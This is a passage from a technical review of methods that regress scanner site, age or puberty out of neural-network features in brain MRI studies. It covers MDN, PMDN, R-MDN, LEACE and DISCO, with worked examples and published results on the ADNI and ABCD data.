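To check whether a network's features still contain the metadata it was trained to hide, researchers should train a new classifier on the finished features, as Zhao and colleagues did. Dinsdale and colleagues instead continued training the original classifier, so a new one might have found more scanner information than they reported. Researchers should also check the network's predictions, because the confounder that Stanley and colleagues planted in simulated brains still affected detection after unlearning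 had hidden it from a classifier.

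## Regressing metadata out of network features

Lu and colleagues built metadata normalisation (MDN), a layer that regresses metadata out of a network's features without an adversary. The layer estimates how much of each feature the metadata explain, subtracts that part and passes on the rest. MDN and its two successors, the penalty (PMDN) and recursive (R-MDN) versions, are the methods that came close to the known accuracy ceiling on artificial images.

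### A regression for every feature

Researchers have long regressed age or site out of brain measurements before giving them to a classifier. This approach is less suited to raw voxels, because a confounder's effect at one voxel depends on the surrounding anatomy. MDN therefore applies the regression to features that the network has computed from the image.

Let $f$ hold the values of one feature for $N$ people, and let $X$ hold their metadata, with one row per person. The columns of $X$ might be age, sex, site (coded as 0 or 1) and a constant. The layer fits the model $f = X\beta + r$ by least squares, which gives

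$$\beta = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top f$$

and passes on the residual

$$r = f - X\beta$$

It repeats this for every feature. If a feature is unrelated to the metadata, $\beta$ is close to zero and the feature hardly changes. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing information from features, proves that taking these residuals removes all linear association with the metadata while changing the features as little as possible.

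### Why the regression includes the diagnosis

Suppose a feature equals 2 × site + label, where the label is 1 for patients and 0 for controls. Site 1 scanned three patients and one control, and site 0 scanned one patient and three controls. The feature averages 2.75 at site 1 and 0.25 at site 0, so a regression on site alone gives a slope of 2.5. Of this, 2 comes from the scanner and 0.5 comes from site 1 having more patients.

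Lu and colleagues correct this by adding the label $y$ as another column:

$$f = X\beta_X + y\beta_y + r$$

The regression now estimates a site effect of 2 and a disease effect of 1, both correct. The layer subtracts only the metadata part, $X\beta_X$, and leaves the disease effect in the feature.

| | Original feature | Site removed, no label column | Site removed, with label column |
|---|---|---|---|
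| Patients, site 1 (three people) | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Control, site 1 (one person) | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Patient, site 0 (one person) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Controls, site 0 (three people) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average patient minus average control | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |

The original gap between patients and controls is 2, but disease accounts for only 1 of it. The correction leaves a gap of exactly 1 when the label column is included. Without that column, it shrinks the true gap to 0.75, the same proportional loss that centring would cause.

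At test time, the layer subtracts $X\beta_X$ from each new person's features, using the $\beta_X$ stored from training. This requires the person's metadata but not their diagnosis label. ComBat with a preserved diagnosis does require the label, because it uses each test subject's diagnosis to compute the harmonised value.

Even the correctly adjusted feature still partly predicts site, averaging 0.75 at site 1 and 0.25 at site 0, because the sites have different proportions of patients. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the conflict described for adversarial training, between removing site overall and removing it within each diagnosis, also holds for linear association.

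Without the label column, the feature in the table has the same average at both sites, but patients and controls at site 1 score 0.5 lower than their counterparts at site 0. With the label column, people with the same diagnosis have the same value wherever they were scanned. This is more useful for a diagnostic network, and it matches the condition that the partial confounder test checks.

He and colleagues found the same problem in real features from chest X-rays. They used LEACE, which ignores the diagnosis, to remove information about whether a patient had a chest tube, but they could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. A version of LEACE that accounted for the diagnosis restored most of the diagnostic performance lost with the original and left a similar amount of information about the tube.

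The label column cannot help if site fully determines diagnosis, because the site and label columns are then identical. The method also assumes that site shifts patients' and controls' features by the same amount.

### Estimating the coefficients from a batch

A network trains on small batches, so the layer never has the features of all $N$ people at once. Lu and colleagues calculate $(X^\top X)^{-1}$ once from everyone's metadata, including the label column if there is one, and estimate the rest from the $M$ people in the batch:

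$$\beta \approx \frac{N}{M}\,(X^\top X)^{-1}\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} x_i f_i$$

This can produce large errors in a small batch. Suppose a batch drawn from the eight people above contains two patients and a control from site 1, and one control from site 0. The formula gives a site effect of 4 and a disease effect of 0, instead of 2 and 1. An ordinary regression on those four people would give the correct values. The error comes from combining a sum over an unrepresentative batch with a matrix that describes all eight people. Subtracting 4 × site would leave a site effect of −2, as large as the original but in the opposite direction.

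Larger batches are more representative, which explains why MDN did better on artificial images as batches grew. At test time, the layer uses a running average of the coefficients, updated after each batch, to smooth out fluctuations.

### Coefficients that persist between batches

Vento and colleagues designed PMDN to avoid these unstable estimates. They made $\beta$ a set of trainable numbers, like the network's other weights, so that it builds up over all the training data. If $\psi$ stands for the layers after the correction, the objective is

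$$\min_{W,\,\beta}\ L_{\text{label}}\big(\psi(f - X\beta),\, y\big) + \lambda\,\lVert f - X\beta\rVert^2$$

where $W$ is the network's weights. The second term is the regression error, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts.

Minimising both terms over all the weights at once would push the network towards features that the metadata explain completely, because that is the easiest way to reduce the regression error. Vento and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by alternating between two steps. It freezes the network and adjusts $\beta$ to reduce the regression error, then freezes $\beta$ and adjusts the network to predict the label better. Each step has its own learning rate, so the algorithm does not need $\lambda$.

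PMDN works with any batch size, but its coefficients can lag behind the features. Suppose $\beta$ for site has settled at 2 and the earlier layers then stop encoding site. While $\beta$ is still 2, subtracting 2 × site adds site information to a feature that no longer contains any. Shah and colleagues also found PMDN hard to tune.

Shah and colleagues' own method, R-MDN, returns to least squares but updates the solution as each person arrives. It stores the current $\beta$ and a matrix $P$, which is the inverse of $X^\top X$ for the people processed so far. When a new person arrives with metadata $x$ (including the label during training) and feature value $z$, the update is

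$$K = \frac{Px}{1 + x^\top P x}, \qquad \beta_{\text{new}} = \beta + K\,(z - x^\top\beta), \qquad P_{\text{new}} = P - Kx^\top P$$

The term in brackets is the error in predicting the new feature value, and $K$ determines how far each coefficient moves in response. Suppose R-MDN has processed the eight people in the example and has the correct effects, 2 for site and 1 for disease. A ninth person, a patient at site 1, has a feature value of 4 instead of the expected 3. The error is 1, and the entries of $K$ for site and disease are both 4/31, or about 0.13, so the estimates become 2.13 and 1.13. A new regression on all nine people would give the same estimates. If R-MDN had already processed 800 people in the same proportions, the site effect would have moved by less than 0.002.

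R-MDN does not need everyone's metadata before training starts, so it suits studies that collect scans over many years. It also does not need large batches. Its main approximation is that the stored estimates include features computed with older network weights. Shah and colleagues found these estimates reliable in practice, and added a regularisation term to limit the effect of noisy data on them.

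### Four diagnoses from three cohorts

Lu and colleagues tested MDN on the UCSF, ADNI and SRI scans described earlier, with site as the only metadata. They trained on all three cohorts but tested only on people from UCSF, where site cannot help distinguish the four groups. The table shows the percentage of each group that each network classified correctly.

| | People | Plain | Batch normalisation | Group normalisation | MDN |
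|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 156 | 8.3% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 41.7% |
| MCI | 335 | 37.8% | 54.6% | 51.4% | 73.7% |
| HIV | 37 | 63.0% | 62.2% | 66.9% | 32.4% |
| HAND | 145 | 42.1% | 55.9% | 52.4% | 42.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | | 37.8% | 45.6% | 46.1% | 47.5% |
| dcor² with site | | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.06 |

MDN beat the plain network by 9.7 points but group normalisation, which does not use metadata, by only 1.4. Group normalisation would have closed that gap by correctly classifying two more of the 37 people with HIV. MDN changed accuracy within individual groups more than it changed the overall score. It was much more accurate for controls and people with MCI, but its accuracy for people with HIV was about half that of the other networks. Even with MDN, the network wrongly assigned a diagnosis to most healthy people.

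The fall in dcor² is clearer evidence that MDN removed site information. Every batch contained ten people from each available combination of site and diagnosis, so MDN achieved this on data already partly rebalanced. All four networks' accuracies may be slightly inflated, because the team trained them until balanced accuracy on the test folds levelled off.

Vento and colleagues used scans from the same three cohorts, but with only 148 people with MCI from UCSF, and added age and sex to the metadata. They tested on people from all three cohorts and averaged the accuracies of the four groups.

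| Batch size | Plain | Adversarial | MDN | PMDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 48.8% | 26.5% | 41.2% | 51.3% |
| 80 | 49.7% | 25.8% | 41.2% | 50.7% |
| 160 | 45.0% | 26.8% | 45.6% | 50.7% |
| 240 | 43.5% | 27.8% | 46.2% | 51.9% |

PMDN was the most accurate method at every batch size, and its accuracy barely changed between them. With batches of 240, it led the plain network by 8.4 points, partly because the plain network got worse as batches grew. With each method at its best batch size, PMDN led by 2.2 points, 51.9% to 49.7%. Some of the accuracy in these scores could also come from a site shortcut.

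The team measured how strongly the networks' outputs were associated with the metadata. With batches of 240, the correlation with age was 0.488 for the plain network and 0.180 for PMDN, and the dcor² with site fell from 0.456 to 0.158. Some association with site should remain, because nobody in the ADNI sample had HIV. Even a perfect HIV detector's answers would have a correlation of −0.50 with whether a scan came from ADNI.

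The adversarial network scored barely above the 25% expected by chance. Its association with site, 0.110, was the lowest at that batch size, but its correlation with age was still 0.382. Vento and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training against several confounders at once. The result is weak evidence against adversarial training in general, because a network that performs near chance has probably failed to train properly, and CF-Net improved accuracy in the HIV study when age was the only confounder.

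### Puberty and sex in the ABCD Study

Shah and colleagues tested R-MDN on 10,686 scans from the first visit of the ABCD Study. The networks predicted sex, and the confounder was a puberty score from 1 to 5, which averaged 2.18 in girls and 1.37 in boys. The batch size was 128, the largest that would fit in memory.

| Method | Accuracy | dcor² with puberty, boys | dcor² with puberty, girls |
|---|---|---|---|
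| Plain network | 86.9% | 0.013 | 0.022 |
| Puberty regressed out of voxels | 84.9% | 0.017 | 0.024 |
| BR-Net | 81.6% | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| MDN | 87.6% | 0.033 | 0.062 |
| PMDN | 86.4% | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| R-MDN | 85.1% | 0.010 | 0.009 |

R-MDN more than halved the dcor² for girls but lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. MDN nearly tripled the dcor². Poor batch estimates could explain the increase, because subtracting too much or too little of the puberty score leaves more of it in the features. Regressing the puberty score out of the voxels before training lowered accuracy without lowering dcor², which supports doing the regression inside the network.

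The comparison between R-MDN and PMDN is less clear. PMDN was more accurate, and its dcor², averaged over boys and girls, was slightly lower (0.007 compared with 0.009). Shah and colleagues favour R-MDN because its accuracy differed by only 0.2 points between the sexes, while PMDN was 4.3 points more accurate for girls. MDN's average gap was also 0.2 points, but the standard deviation across test folds was 8.4, so some of its networks must have been much more accurate for one sex.

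The plain network's dcor² values were all small, so it is unclear how much the network relied on puberty. Shah and colleagues did not report accuracy on boys and girls matched for puberty, whereas Zhao and colleagues did in their study of older adolescents. R-MDN's lower accuracy could therefore mean that it lost a shortcut or some real information about sex.

The heat maps are inconclusive. The cerebellum was among the ten most important regions for the plain network but not for R-MDN. Earlier work had found that puberty affected the cerebellum most, but had also linked the cerebellum to sex differences before adolescence.

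### ADNI scans collected over time

A second experiment used 3,880 ADNI scans from 573 people, with age and sex as the metadata. Over five training stages, ordered by the year of the scan, the network learned to distinguish controls, people with MCI and people with Alzheimer's disease. After the last stage, R-MDN's dcor² with the metadata was 0.05 for controls, 0.08 for MCI and 0.09 for Alzheimer's disease, compared with 0.20, 0.20 and 0.25 for the plain network. PMDN reduced dcor² by similar amounts for controls and MCI, but hardly at all for Alzheimer's disease, where it was 0.24.

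The plain network and PMDN were slightly more accurate on average than R-MDN. When trained on the first stage alone, however, R-MDN did better on scans from later years, which Shah and colleagues attribute to its ignoring age and sex. This comparison is weak evidence because only six of the first-stage scans were from people with Alzheimer's disease. The metadata left out site and field strength, so R-MDN could not correct for ADNI's change of scanners.

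### Traces that a linear regression leaves

All three methods remove only linear association. Suppose a feature is 1 for half the people at site 1, −1 for the other half, and 0 for everyone at site 0. Its average is 0 at both sites, so the regression subtracts nothing, but the next layer can still identify the site from the feature's distance from zero. He et al. make the same point about linear erasure in general, so they test their features with non-linear classifiers.

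Lu and colleagues suggest that correcting several layers in turn may gradually remove non-linear traces, and on artificial images several MDN layers worked better than one. Several layers did worse than one in an experiment by Shah and colleagues on 10,015 images of skin lesions, with age as the confounder. They tried R-MDN in every block of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches. Accuracy was 53% or 55%, depending on the exact position, compared with 71% for the plain network, and dcor² hardly improved or got worse. A single R-MDN layer near the output gave an accuracy of 69% and reduced dcor² from 0.086 to 0.048. PMDN in the same position raised dcor² to 0.260.

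Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger (2025), in *DISCO*, replace the regression with a non-linear penalty. During training, they penalise the distance correlation between the network's predictions and the confounders among people with the same or similar labels. The trained network needs only the image as input. On six datasets, the method performed as well as or better than existing methods.

### Metadata missing from the regression

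A confounder that is not a column of $X$ can remain in the features. In the three-cohort experiments, for example, the regression could not correct for differences between ADNI's hospitals, because ADNI counted as a single site. Kavak and colleagues show that their own method has the same limit, since predictions that are independent of every recorded confounder can still depend on an unrecorded one.

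MDN, PMDN and R-MDN also need each new person's metadata, and an error in the metadata changes the features directly. In the eight-person example, recording a site 1 scan as site 0 would leave the feature 2 units too high, twice the effect of the disease.

As with ComBat, a new hospital would first have to supply some of its own scans. The three-cohort experiments did not test the case of a new hospital, because every site in the test data had also contributed training scans. Age and puberty are easier to handle because their coefficients can apply to people at any hospital.

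Ordinary LEACE doesn't need metadata at test time. It uses the metadata to find which combinations of features are associated with the confounder, then removes them from every new scan. However, it changes the features more. If the feature in the eight-person example were the only one, LEACE would have to erase it completely, including the disease effect, because any nonzero multiple of it would still be associated with site.

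### Tests by other groups

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from overlapping groups of researchers, and Ehsan Adeli and Kilian Pohl co-wrote all three papers. *RegBN* (Ghahremani and Wachinger, 2023) compared MDN and PMDN with a new method, also called RegBN. The comparison classified dementia in ADNI from MRI and tabular clinical data, using the methods to remove overlap between the two inputs. Balanced accuracy was 48.3% with batch normalisation, 50.1% with MDN, 49.6% with PMDN and 52.3% with RegBN. The standard deviations across folds were between 3.7 and 7.5 points, so the test does not show that MDN or PMDN helped.

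Their experiments on artificial images are more informative, because they gave the methods 16 columns of metadata, most of them irrelevant. In the harder of the two experiments, a model that ignored the confounder could reach at most 75% accuracy. A convolutional network reached 85.2% with batch normalisation, 82.2% with MDN and 84.3% with PMDN, so MDN and PMDN left most of the shortcut in place. With RegBN it reached 76.8%.

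This matters for large pools of scans, where site alone can require dozens of columns. With 41 sites and batches of 128, each batch would have about three people per site. Ghahremani and Wachinger attribute PMDN's poor result to training its coefficients only to improve the network's predictions. Vento and colleagues' published algorithm instead trains them on the regression error, so this comparison may have used a different version.

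Luu and Tuchinov did not test MDN, but they tried a similar correction, subtracting each dataset's average features, and it did not help significantly. One version weighted every scan type equally in the average, which is close to regressing out the dataset with a label column included. This version also failed, even though it used the true labels of the unseen scans.

Luu and Tuchinov applied LEACE, one of the stronger methods they tried, to the networks' features. The accuracy of identifying the dataset fell from at least 0.84 to at most 0.26, but the accuracy of identifying the scan type also fell, by 0.14 to 0.24. Removing the same number of random directions lowered scan-type accuracy by no more than 0.05, so dataset and scan-type information must partly overlap in the features. These features were frozen, whereas a network trained with an MDN layer could learn features for which subtracting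 a constant for each site is enough.
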